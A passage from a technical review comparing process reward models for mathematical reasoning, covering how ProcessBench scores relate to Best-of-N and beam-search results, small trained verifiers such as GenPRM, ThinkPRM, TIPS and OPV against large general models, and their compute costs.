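The Qwen team's comparison of 11 PRMs has a wider range of Best-of-8 scores, from 61.6 to 69.3. Of the 55 pairs of PRMs, 38 have the same order on Best-of-8 and ProcessBench, 13 have opposite orders and 4 are tied, for a Somers' D of 0.45. Most of that association comes from the team's two filtered PRMs, which lead on both tests. Among the other nine, Somers' D is only 0.17. The −0.05 therefore understates how closely the two abilities can be related, but the relation does look weak among ordinary PRMs.

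### Evidence from 2026

More recent experiments show that the narrow range of Best-of-N scores does not fully explain the disagreement. Jia and colleagues trained six PRMs on the same base model and had them pick among solutions from three generators. The Best-of-N averages ran from 46.1 to 55.2, a much wider spread, largely because one generator was weak enough for the choice of solution to matter a lot. The rankings still differed. The PRM trained with the Math-Shepherd method came last on ProcessBench but third on Best-of-N. The PRM trained with SCAN, a method for cleaning up Monte Carlo labels, came second-last on ProcessBench but second on Best-of-N. The PRM trained with the paper's new method came first on both.

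In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a single method to train PRMs on human step labels, final-answer labels, or both. Each PRM estimates the probability that a step breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. The table also includes two direct tests of usefulness. In beam search, the PRM ranks unfinished solutions and the generator continues only the best few. In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores help to train a generator, and the table gives the generator's accuracy after training.

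| Training labels | Best-of-N | ProcessBench F1 | Beam search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 56.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

The first two rows show the same reversal, though the 2.1-point gap on ProcessBench is at most slightly larger than sampling error. Adding step labels to final-answer labels raised the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points but the Best-of-N score by only 0.2. A developer who looked only at Best-of-N would have concluded that the step labels barely helped.

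This work also suggests a cause of disagreement that the Qwen team did not discuss. Newer generators often make a mistake and then correct it. A PRM trained to find the first error may reject such a solution even though its final reasoning is sound. In Gan and colleagues' comparison, one standard PRM trained only on step labels picked right answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model's solutions 46.0% of the time, while a single sample from that model was right 51.6% of the time. But removing the repair probability from the new method lowered its Best-of-N average by only 0.8 points, so corrected mistakes may not be the main cause.

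The two measures can also diverge during a verifier's training. In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator and its verifier together over several rounds. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the PRMs' accuracy on individual steps rose steadily, but their Best-of-N accuracy eventually fell. The step test excluded solutions that contained wrong steps but reached the right answer, so getting better at detecting these cannot explain the rise in step accuracy. The results come from very small models and step labels written by GPT-4o, and may not hold for larger verifiers.

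Outside mathematics, the ability to pick good answers and the ability to find bad steps may be more closely linked. Fan and colleagues found that, among judges of tool-using agents, those that judged steps more accurately also judged final results more accurately.

### Which measure suits which use

A developer who only wants more right answers should test verifiers with Best-of-N, using the generator and number of samples planned for actual use. The comparison should include a random pick and majority voting, which needs only the same samples. To help, the verifier must rank solutions to the same problem well. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that gives four responses the same top score. The best has a quality of 0.90, but picking among the tied responses gives an expected quality of about 0.74. The judge's scores could still correlate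 well with quality across the whole dataset if it can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

How a verifier scores solutions can matter as much as its skill. When Zhang and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview to pick solutions by the share of steps it judged correct, it scored 65.3 on Best-of-8, compared with 67.6 when it compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. No one could have predicted this difference from its ProcessBench score of 71.5.

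ProcessBench is the better guide when someone will rely on the reasoning itself, as in checking a proof, marking a student's work or selecting sound solutions as training data. For these uses, the 521 solutions with right answers and wrong steps are worth scoring separately, because their errors can't be found by checking final answers. A PRM intended for beam search is best tested in beam search. In Gan and colleagues' experiment, the two single-source PRMs are about two points apart on both Best-of-N and ProcessBench, but almost ten points apart in beam search.

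Reinforcement learning results are the hardest to predict from either score. Checking the reasoning can help. In *PRIME* (2026), a generator was rewarded only if its answer was right and a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, found the reasoning sound. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, this raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.1% to 41.7%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter one from 43.2% to 47.1%. But a PRM can also make training worse, as it did in Gan and colleagues' experiment, where only a trial training run would have revealed the problem. Reinforcement learning reached 63.0% with no PRM, higher than with either the steps-only PRM or the answers-only one.

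## Small trained verifiers against large general models on ProcessBench

Several papers report that a small PRM beats a much larger general model on ProcessBench. Whether that is impressive depends on which large model the small one was compared with, how much text each model generated before answering, and where the small model's training data came from.

### The scores that newer papers still use

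In December 2024, the best general models were well ahead of small trained verifiers on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues tested five existing PRMs with 1.5B to 8B parameters, and their average balanced F1 ranged from 26.6 to 42.1. The team's own 7B model, fine-tuned on PRM800K, reached 56.5. GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a prompted critic. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, scored 87.9.

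A month later, the same group released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5, and a 72B version, which scored 78.3. The 7B model beat GPT-4o by almost 12 points, even though it only scores each step and doesn't generate a written critique. It also beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (61.2), whose labels had helped filter its training data.

Beating GPT-4o has therefore meant little since January 2025, but papers still often use it as a baseline. *GPRM*, from November 2026, compares against GPT-4o's score of 61.9.

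Parameter count did not reliably predict scores even among general models. In the 2024 results, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5, below both Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (52.2) and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (49.3). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result on flawed solutions only, 200 from each subset. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B identified the first wrong step in 52.0% of the GSM8K solutions, 38.0% of the MATH ones and 33.0% of the Omni-MATH ones, compared with 48.5%, 33.0% and 32.0% for Mistral-Small-24B. With samples this small, the two models are roughly tied.

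### GenPRM: a written check and a program for every step

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in April 2025, made one of the best-known claims that small trained verifiers beat large general models. GenPRM is a generative PRM that writes an analysis of each step and a Python program to test the step, then reads the program's output before giving a verdict.

Its training data began with the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 2,048 solutions to each, and the team kept only the problems that produced both right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct then continued the solutions from each step, as in the Monte Carlo method. It wrote 128 continuations per step for problems it rarely solved, 64 for most others and 32 for the easiest.

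GenPRM's labels differ from ordinary Monte Carlo labels because they depend on how much a step changes the chance of success. If $v_t$ is the share of continuations after step t that reach the right answer, the relative progress of the step is

$$P_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{t-1}}$$

A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. In the robe problem, suppose all the continuations succeed after step 1 but only one in eight succeeds after "white fiber is double the blue". The ratio is 0.125, so the step gets a label of 0, whereas the hard Monte Carlo label would be 1. On a hard problem, a sound step might lower the chance of success only from 10% to 9%. Its ratio is 0.9, so it counts as correct. But the method still misses "one bolt less", because that mistake does not reduce the chance of reaching 3.

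Next, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an analysis and a program for each step, received the program's output and gave a verdict. Zhao and colleagues discarded a whole solution if a language-model judge disagreed with the relative-progress label on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples. The team used these to fine-tune three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had already learned to reason from text written by the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

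GenPRM can check a solution several times. For each step, it averages the probabilities of "yes, this step is correct" across the checks and accepts the step if the average is at least 0.5. The paper calls this majority voting. Because GenPRM averages each step separately, votes for an error can't be split among several positions.

| GenPRM size | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
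| 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

The 1.5B model trails GPT-4o by 4.6 points with one check and leads by 1.5 points with eight, though that lead is within sampling error. The 7B model trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by 3.1 points with one check and leads by 2.2 points with eight, a lead just about large enough to be significant at this level of accuracy.

That lead comes from the harder subsets. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, gives the 7B model's eight-check scores as 81.0 on GSM8K, 85.7 on MATH, 78.4 on OlympiadBench and 76.8 on Omni-MATH. The 72B PRM scores 6.3 points higher on GSM8K and 4.1 to 5.7 points lower on the other three.

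Most of GenPRM's strength comes from the written analysis. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model on the same data to answer only yes or no, and it scored 60.0, about 15 points below GenPRM with one check. With eight checks, GenPRM scored 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis and 80.5 when it also wrote and ran code. The code may help a little, but the 1.2-point difference could be due to chance.

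The new relative-progress labels also add little. With one check, the 7B model scored 73.2 using ordinary hard Monte Carlo labels and 75.2 using relative-progress labels with a cut-off of 0.8. Cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5 gave 73.5, and a cut-off of 1.0 gave 72.3. The paper compares these cut-offs on ProcessBench itself, so the best score is probably slightly inflated.

QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training checks, scores 83.7 in the same table, higher than every version of GenPRM, including the 32B version with eight checks. GenPRM's training thus gave a 7B model much of the 32B model's skill as a verifier.

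### ThinkPRM and the failures of untrained judges

QwQ-32B's score shows that a reasoning model can be a strong verifier without special training, but reasoning models can also be unreliable judges. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) examined their failures in *Process Reward Models That Think* and trained a verifier, ThinkPRM, to avoid them.

Researchers prompted four open reasoning models to judge solutions from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the two hardest ProcessBench subsets. Many outputs contained no usable verdict. Some gave the verdict in the wrong format, and in others the model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Some models kept reconsidering until they ran out of tokens, and some repeated themselves endlessly. In one published example, QwQ-32B-Preview had to check values of a simple fraction and got stuck repeating a sentence about what the problem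 said.

Longer checks tended to be less accurate. For the 14B model, accurate checks mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000, close to the 8,192-token limit.

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it was correctly formatted, had at most 4,096 tokens and matched the human label for every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,100 steps and average 1,037 tokens. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

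The table gives the F1 scores before and after this training, with the share of unusable outputs in brackets.

| Base model | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after | Omni-MATH before | Omni-MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
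| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

These scores are as high as o1-mini's but come from an easier task, in which ThinkPRM only had to say whether the whole solution was correct, not where the first error was. Khalifa and colleagues give random baselines of 39.1 and 32.7, far above what guessing a step number would score. Guessing yes or no at random would give an ordinary F1 of about 40 and 33 for recognising error-free solutions in these subsets, so the paper probably calculated something close to that metric.

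Scores depend heavily on the task. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) later scored ThinkPRM-14B on finding the first error. It got 53.9 on OlympiadBench and 52.9 on Omni-MATH, and averaged 59.1 over the four subsets. By that measure, ThinkPRM-14B is slightly below GPT-4o.

Part of ThinkPRM's gain also comes from comparing it with a poorly prompted judge. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained 14B model to look for the first bad step before giving its verdict, its scores rose from 72.8 to 77.7 on OlympiadBench and from 67.8 to 76.6 on Omni-MATH. The trained model still scored nine or ten points higher. QwQ-32B-Preview was even more sensitive to the prompt, scoring 69.0 on Omni-MATH when it looked for the first bad step and 36.6 when it had to give a verdict on every step.

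The training clearly makes small reasoning models more dependable. More than half of the 1.5B model's outputs had been unusable, so training may mostly have taught it to complete the task. Training must have done more for the 14B model, since it fixed at most a fifth of that model's outputs but also outperformed the better prompt.

### Training without a stronger teacher

GenPRM and ThinkPRM both learned from checks written by a 32B model. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) tested whether many checks by an ordinary model could replace a better teacher.

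Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Qwen3-32B then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and the researchers took a majority vote on each step. They picked one check whose verdicts all matched the vote and used it as the training example. The 14B PRM trained on these examples scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 when trained on single checks and 66.4 when trained on checks by a model that knew the right answer.

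Rahman and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer led the checker to judge the outcome, and so to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right. The 1.1-point difference between voting and knowing the answer is too small to prove this. But voting clearly improved the labels. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves and agreed with the vote on 89% of them, compared with 76% for single checks.

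In the most informative version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, checked them and served as the base for the PRM, with no larger model involved. As a prompted critic with eight votes, the same model had scored 52.2 in December 2024. Training on its own combined judgements raised its score to 65.1, about three points above GPT-4o, a difference slightly larger than sampling error.

This is good evidence that a small trained model can beat a larger general one without learning from it. But the larger model is GPT-4o, and *ScalePRM* compares its models only with critics that do not reason at length, a limit its authors acknowledge. Its results table also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is half the size of the small trained model and scores six points higher.

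Gadetsky and colleagues removed even the written checks. Their unsupervised PRM learns from the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. They place several solutions in one prompt, each with a guess at its first error, and use these probabilities to score how plausible the whole set of guesses is. They then train the PRM to make guesses that score well together. At test time, the PRM processes one solution at a time.

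The unsupervised PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues scores 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, for an average of 48.4. It beat the untrained judge by about 11 points, but that judge does not write critiques. When Zheng and colleagues let the same base model write critiques and vote, it scored 52.2. The trained PRM therefore takes little compute to run, but it is not more accurate than its own base model used this way. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their PRM may be worse than supervised ones at locating errors.

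### General models and trained verifiers in 2026

In the most useful recent comparison, Fan and colleagues tested a 4B verifier trained with a method called TIPS against two general models from 2026, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as critics.

TIPS needs only 3,200 solutions and a record of whether each final answer is right. The model attempts each solution several times, each time writing out its reasoning, labeling each step and then judging whether the whole solution is correct. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if that overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the step labels are right. The idea is that checking the steps properly helps the model judge the outcome, so rewarding correct verdicts also encourages careful checking.

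| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
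| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Training raises the 4B reasoning model's score by 25 points, putting it almost six points ahead of both 2026 general models, a gap well beyond sampling error. Its lead is largest on the two Olympiad-level subsets, while on GSM8K it is level with GPT-5.4-Instruct.

The untrained 4B model did worst on grade-school problems, the easiest of the four subsets. Weak mathematics is unlikely to be the reason, because the model did better on Olympiad problems. It may have judged short, informal solutions too strictly or failed to give usable verdicts, so some of the 25-point gain from training probably comes from learning the test's grading standard or answer format instead of mathematics.

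The general models may also be capable of higher scores than these. The name GPT-5.4-Instruct suggests a version that answers without a long reasoning phase, and it would be odd for a 2026 model at full strength to score eight points below o1-mini. The three Claude models in *LeanPRM* averaged about five points more than Claude Opus 4.7 does here, and the 4B verifier's 85.2 only ties those scores. The safest conclusion is that a 4B model trained for this task, which is small enough to run on a laptop, can match general models from 2026 on ProcessBench and beat them under some settings.

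TIPS does not seem to have taught Qwen3-4B-Thinking to ignore wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, even though it rewards the model for calling those solutions correct. If the model's two accuracies on Omni-MATH are both about 80%, it finds about 607 of the 759 errors. Only 500 of the 759 are in solutions with wrong answers, so the model must find at least about 107 in solutions with right answers.

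The method can fail with a weaker base model. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect the model learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome. They recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the checks start to get shorter, a rule that requires no step labels.

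Other trained verifiers from 2026 score lower. Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on both step and final-answer labels. It beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2 points on MATH but scores lower overall, which they attribute to the Qwen model having many more step labels. Training a small verifier does not guarantee a high score, since Lee and colleagues got only 27.7 with Monte Carlo labels.

### How much of the skill came from a larger model

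The next table shows what a larger model contributed to each verifier's training data and the verifier's average score for finding the first error.

| Verifier | Average F1 | Contribution of a larger model | Other source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | A 72B judge helped filter the labels | Monte Carlo |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks | 80.5 | QwQ-32B wrote all the checks | Monte Carlo, as relative progress |
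| ThinkPRM-14B | 59.1 | QwQ-32B-Preview wrote all the checks | Human labels from PRM800K |
| ScalePRM, 14B | 67.5 | Qwen3-32B wrote and voted on the checks | None |
| ScalePRM, 14B, own checks | 65.1 | None | None |
| Unsupervised PRM, 14B | 48.4 | None | None |
| TIPS, 4B reasoning model | 85.2 | None for the checks | Final answers |

The highest and lowest scores both belong to verifiers trained without checks from a larger model, so a larger teacher is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The base model seems to matter more. TIPS started from a 2025 model that already reasoned at length, while ScalePRM and the unsupervised PRM started from a 2024 model that did not. When Fan and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Instruct to output labels without reasoning first, training raised its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could reason.

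*ScalePRM* found no benefit from having its PRM explain its verdicts. The PRM scored 67.5 when it gave only verdicts and 65.7 when it also explained them. The most likely reason is that its base model had never learned to use a long explanation to catch its own mistakes. However, the difference is small enough to be chance.

The table also understates how much larger models helped. GenPRM and ThinkPRM-14B began as models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they learned to reason from a large model before they were trained to verify. GenPRM-7B is therefore small to run, but it learned to verify with a larger model's help.

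A small trained verifier does not always beat a larger prompted one. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) compared the two at selecting answers to questions about tables. A fine-tuned 7B generative PRM did worse than a prompted 32B judge. A fine-tuned 32B PRM caught up with the judge but gained only a limited advantage over it.

### Counting the computation

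A small model that writes thousands of tokens can cost more to run than a large one that only reads. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a standard estimate, in which a model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it processes. Suppose a verifier reads a problem and solution with L tokens in total, then writes k checks of W tokens each. If it reads the text only once, the cost is about

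$$C \approx 2P(L + kW)$$

A discriminative PRM generates no text, so its compute is 2PL. The table assumes 500 tokens for the problem and solution and 2,000 for each GenPRM check, which is only a guess. For TIPS, it uses about 1,830 tokens, the average that Fan and colleagues report for the Instruct model during training.

| Verifier | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
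| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0 | 7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 1,830 | 19 | 77.7 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 2,000 | 35 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0 | 72 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks | 16,000 | 231 | 80.5 |

On these assumptions, GenPRM-7B beats the 72B PRM only by using about three times as much computation. The conclusion does not depend much on the guesses. Setting the two costs equal gives

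$$7(L + 8W) = 72L$$

so W is about 1.2L. GenPRM-7B with eight checks is cheaper than the 72B PRM only if each check is less than about 1.2 times as long as the text it reads. Since GenPRM writes an analysis and a program for every step, its checks are almost certainly longer than that.

The claim about GPT-4o is better supported on compute, though the lead in score is within the noise. Eight checks by a 1.5B model take about as much compute as one check of the same length by a 12B model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but the model very probably uses more than 12 billion parameters per token.

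Eight checks by a 7B model take about as much compute as one check of the same length by a 56B model. QwQ-32B is smaller than that and scores higher than GenPRM-7B, its student. If its 83.7 came from a single check, QwQ-32B would also use less compute than GenPRM-7B with eight votes, unless its checks were more than about 1.75 times as long.

A small verifier can use a lot of compute if it takes many samples. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* lists scores for FlexiVe, a 14B verifier, that average 86.3 with 64 samples, close to o1-mini. If each sample is as long as an ordinary check, 64 of them use as much compute as one check by a model with almost 900 billion parameters. The survey gives the wrong base model for the unsupervised PRM, so its entries need some caution.

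TIPS provides the best evidence that small verifiers can be accurate while using little computation. Its 4B Instruct model's score is not significantly different from the 72B PRM's, at roughly a quarter of the computation. The 4B reasoning model scores seven points higher than the PRM. It generates more tokens, but on a 500-token input it would still use less computation than the PRM if it ran a single check of up to 8,500 tokens.

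Time and memory also matter. A model writes tokens one after another but can read a whole solution at once, so writing a check takes longer than reading would for the same number of operations. Small models need much less memory, however. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model's weights take 14 gigabytes and a 72B model's take 144, more than most single graphics processors can hold. A developer with modest hardware may therefore prefer eight checks by the 7B model even if they use more computation.

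The verifier's share of the total computation also depends on the generator. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) estimates the computation needed to generate a solution and run a separate PRM over it as 2R(N + M), where R is the number of tokens in the solution and N and M are the parameter counts of the generator and the PRM. With a 1.5B generator, a 7B PRM accounts for 82% of the computation. Some verifiers also require more computation from the generator. GPRM judges a step partly by how later steps use it, so a search that uses GPRM must complete the solution before scoring the step.

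A developer could instead use the same computation to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues compared the two options on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Majority voting was more accurate with a small token budget, and using more computation for GenPRM's checks was the better choice only with a large one.

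## OPV-Bench: a trained verifier on summaries of long reasoning

The solutions in ProcessBench average fewer than ten steps, but reasoning models write far more than that before they answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 of these long traces, which averaged 4,418 tokens. Their annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant. They also found about 68% of the reflections, the passages where a model reconsiders its earlier work, useless.

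The first wrong step is hard to define in such a trace. On the robe problem, a model might write "white fiber is double the blue, so 4 bolts" and then "wait, it is half as much, so 1 bolt". The first statement is wrong, but nothing in the final solution depends on it. If corrected mistakes don't count, annotators have to read past every error to check whether the model later corrects it. He et al. reduced the work by dividing each trace into an average of 16 sections and labeling those instead of individual steps.

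The Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV) looks for the first wrong step in a summary of a reasoning trace. Another model writes the summary by condensing the trace into the line of argument that leads to the answer. OPV-Bench, released with OPV in late 2025, contains about 2,200 such summaries labelled by experts.

### From traces to labelled summaries

The OPV team collected about a million problems from public datasets, 10,000 from a mathematics forum, and 1,000 from the Putnam and USAMO competitions. The problems range from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. The team dropped multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by guessing. It also removed problems that matched or closely resembled those in several public benchmarks. These benchmarks include all four sources of ProcessBench, which makes ProcessBench a useful outside test for OPV.

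DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models wrote 8 to 12 traces for each problem. Reasoning models normally follow a trace with a short solution, but these solutions left out crucial steps, even with better prompts. DeepSeek-V3 therefore rewrote each trace, usually as 5 to 15 steps.

Three experts with access to a reference solution checked each summary. They identified the first wrong step, if any, and gave a brief reason. A step did not count as wrong if two or three sentences would fix it. A summary counted as clean only if all three experts accepted it, and as flawed if at least two found an error and the steps they chose were within a two-step window. ProcessBench required agreement on the exact step.

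| OPV-Bench subset | Flawed | Clean | Flawed solutions on which all three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School (K-12) | 82 | 119 | 76.8% |
| High-school competitions | 398 | 402 | 85.4% |
| Undergraduate | 600 | 600 | 100% |

In ProcessBench, annotators agreed less as the problems got harder. In OPV-Bench, agreement on the undergraduate problems is perfect, probably because the team kept only unanimous labels for that subset. If so, the subset leaves out the errors that experts find hardest to agree on.

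### Training on the least certain cases

OPV is a 32-billion-parameter model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B. It writes out a check before giving its verdict, as GenPRM and ThinkPRM do, but unlike them it was trained on new expert labels collected in rounds.

In each round, the current verifier judged unlabelled summaries, and the team measured how consistent its verdicts were. About 80% of the summaries sent to the experts were those with the least consistent verdicts. The other 20% were a random sample of those with consistent verdicts, included to catch confident mistakes. The team then used the new labels for rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several checks, and only those that reach the right verdict become training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for verdicts that match the labels. The last stage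 of reinforcement learning ran for 80 steps.

The team published results for several stages of training. The table shows the results on the undergraduate subset when the prompt included no reference answer. The last two columns can be calculated from the published accuracies because the subset has equal numbers of flawed and clean summaries.

| Stage | Clean summaries accepted | Flawed summaries flagged at any step | First error named exactly |
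|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.9% | 43% | 27% |
| After round 1 | 86.3% | 44% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 73.7% | 69% | 43% |
| After round 3, before the last reinforcement learning | 65.1% | 81% | 58% |
| Final OPV | 72.5% | 82% | 58% |

Round 1 changed almost nothing. The next two rounds made the verifier much better at finding errors but also much more likely to reject clean summaries. Reinforcement learning then recovered about seven points of the lost accuracy on clean summaries without missing more errors.

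### What the headline F1 counts

OPV's headline score is an F1 of 83.1 on OPV-Bench, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview. This is not the balanced F1 used for ProcessBench. It is the ordinary F1, with clean summaries as the positive class. If the verifier handles a share a of the $n_a$ flawed summaries correctly and accepts a share b of the $n_b$ clean ones, the score is

$$F1 = \frac{2bn_b}{(1+b)n_b + (1-a)n_a}$$

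By this measure, a verifier that accepts every summary in OPV-Bench already scores 67.5.

The scores also depend on what counts as a correct verdict. OPV-Bench scores each verifier under three rules, which require it to name the exact step where the error occurs, name a step close to it, or only flag an error somewhere. Pooling the three subsets under the loosest rule, without reference answers, gives 83.2 for OPV and 76.5 for Qwen3-Max-Preview. These results are so close to the headline figures that the headline figures very probably give credit for flagging any step.

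The next table pools the subsets in the same way for several of the models that the team tested.

| Verifier | Clean accepted | Flawed flagged at any step | First error named exactly | Ordinary F1, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV, 32B | 81% | 85% | 63% | 83 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79% | 72% | 43% | 76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 78% | 42% | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78% | 66% | 36% | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, OPV's base | 93% | 45% | 30% | 76 |

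The base model misses more than half of the flawed summaries, but it ties with Qwen3-Max-Preview on the ordinary F1 because it accepts nearly all the clean ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the discriminative PRM in the comparison, is even more lenient. On the undergraduate subset, it accepts 94% of the clean summaries and flags only 27% of the flawed ones.

OPV's lead grows under a stricter metric that requires verifiers to name the exact step where an error occurs. Its balanced F1 is about 71, compared with 56 for Qwen3-Max-Preview. Nearly all of the lead comes from finding more errors, since the two accept similar shares of error-free summaries. The gap is far too large to be sampling error.

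It is less clear how much we can learn about model size from the win. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet* reports that Qwen3-Max-Preview has more than a trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as OPV. But Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* describes the preview as a version of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, and Instruct models usually answer without a long reasoning phase, whereas OPV was built on a reasoning model. The OPV team also calls its larger rivals open-source, but Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* page lists the September 2025 release as closed. Epoch now ranks that release 112th of 242 models, so OPV's win over the preview is only weak evidence of how it compares with today's best general models.

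### The lead disappears on ProcessBench

The same team chose the problems, wrote the summary prompt, set the labelling rules and trained the verifier. Keeping the test summaries out of training stops OPV from memorising them, but OPV can still learn the team's conventions, which the general models were not trained on. These include which gaps the experts tolerate and where they usually place an error that spans several steps.

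ProcessBench can be used to check this, because Zheng and colleagues used their own experts and rules. The OPV team tested the same models on it and published an ordinary F1 for each subset. The table shows the results converted to balanced F1, with exact steps and no reference answers. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four subsets.

| Verifier | OPV-Bench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
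| OPV, 32B | 71 | 83 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 56 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 49 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 45 | 81 |

OPV's training raised its base model's score by about 26 points on OPV-Bench but only about two on ProcessBench. On ProcessBench, all three large general models score slightly higher than OPV, though the gaps are about as large as chance could produce. When a verifier only has to detect that a solution contains an error, without locating it, OPV scores 94 on ProcessBench and its base model scores 95.

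OPV's improvement on OPV-Bench clearly does not carry over in full to solutions that other people labelled, but this doesn't prove that OPV merely learned its team's conventions. More than half of OPV-Bench is undergraduate mathematics, which ProcessBench mostly lacks, and OPV may have become better at checking it. The base model also had less room to improve on ProcessBench, where some of the remaining mistakes may be errors in the labels. The general models might also have seen ProcessBench during training, as it has been public since 2024.

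When the prompt included a reference answer, OPV flagged 96% of the flawed undergraduate summaries, up from 82% without one, and accepted just as many clean ones. Qwen3-Max-Preview's detection rate rose only from 63% to 67%. The experts who labeled the summaries also had reference solutions, so OPV may have learned to use them as the experts did. New experts could relabel a few hundred of the summaries under their own rules to show how much of OPV's lead depends on the original experts' rules.

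*Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* (Gao, Gu et al., 2025) reports that OPV scores above 85% on ProcessBench and beats o1-mini, but does not specify which F1 it uses. Under ProcessBench's own rule, OPV scores 83 and o1-mini scores 88, so the claim probably depends on accepting nearby steps for OPV but not for o1-mini.

### What a summary can hide or repair

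OPV-Bench labels apply to the summary, not to the trace behind it. Suppose a trace for the robe problem says "half as much means one bolt less", and the summariser writes "half of 2 is 1". The summary no longer contains the error, so the experts correctly label it clean, and OPV gets credit for accepting it. Sound reasoning can also be labelled flawed if the summariser leaves out a justification that was in the trace.

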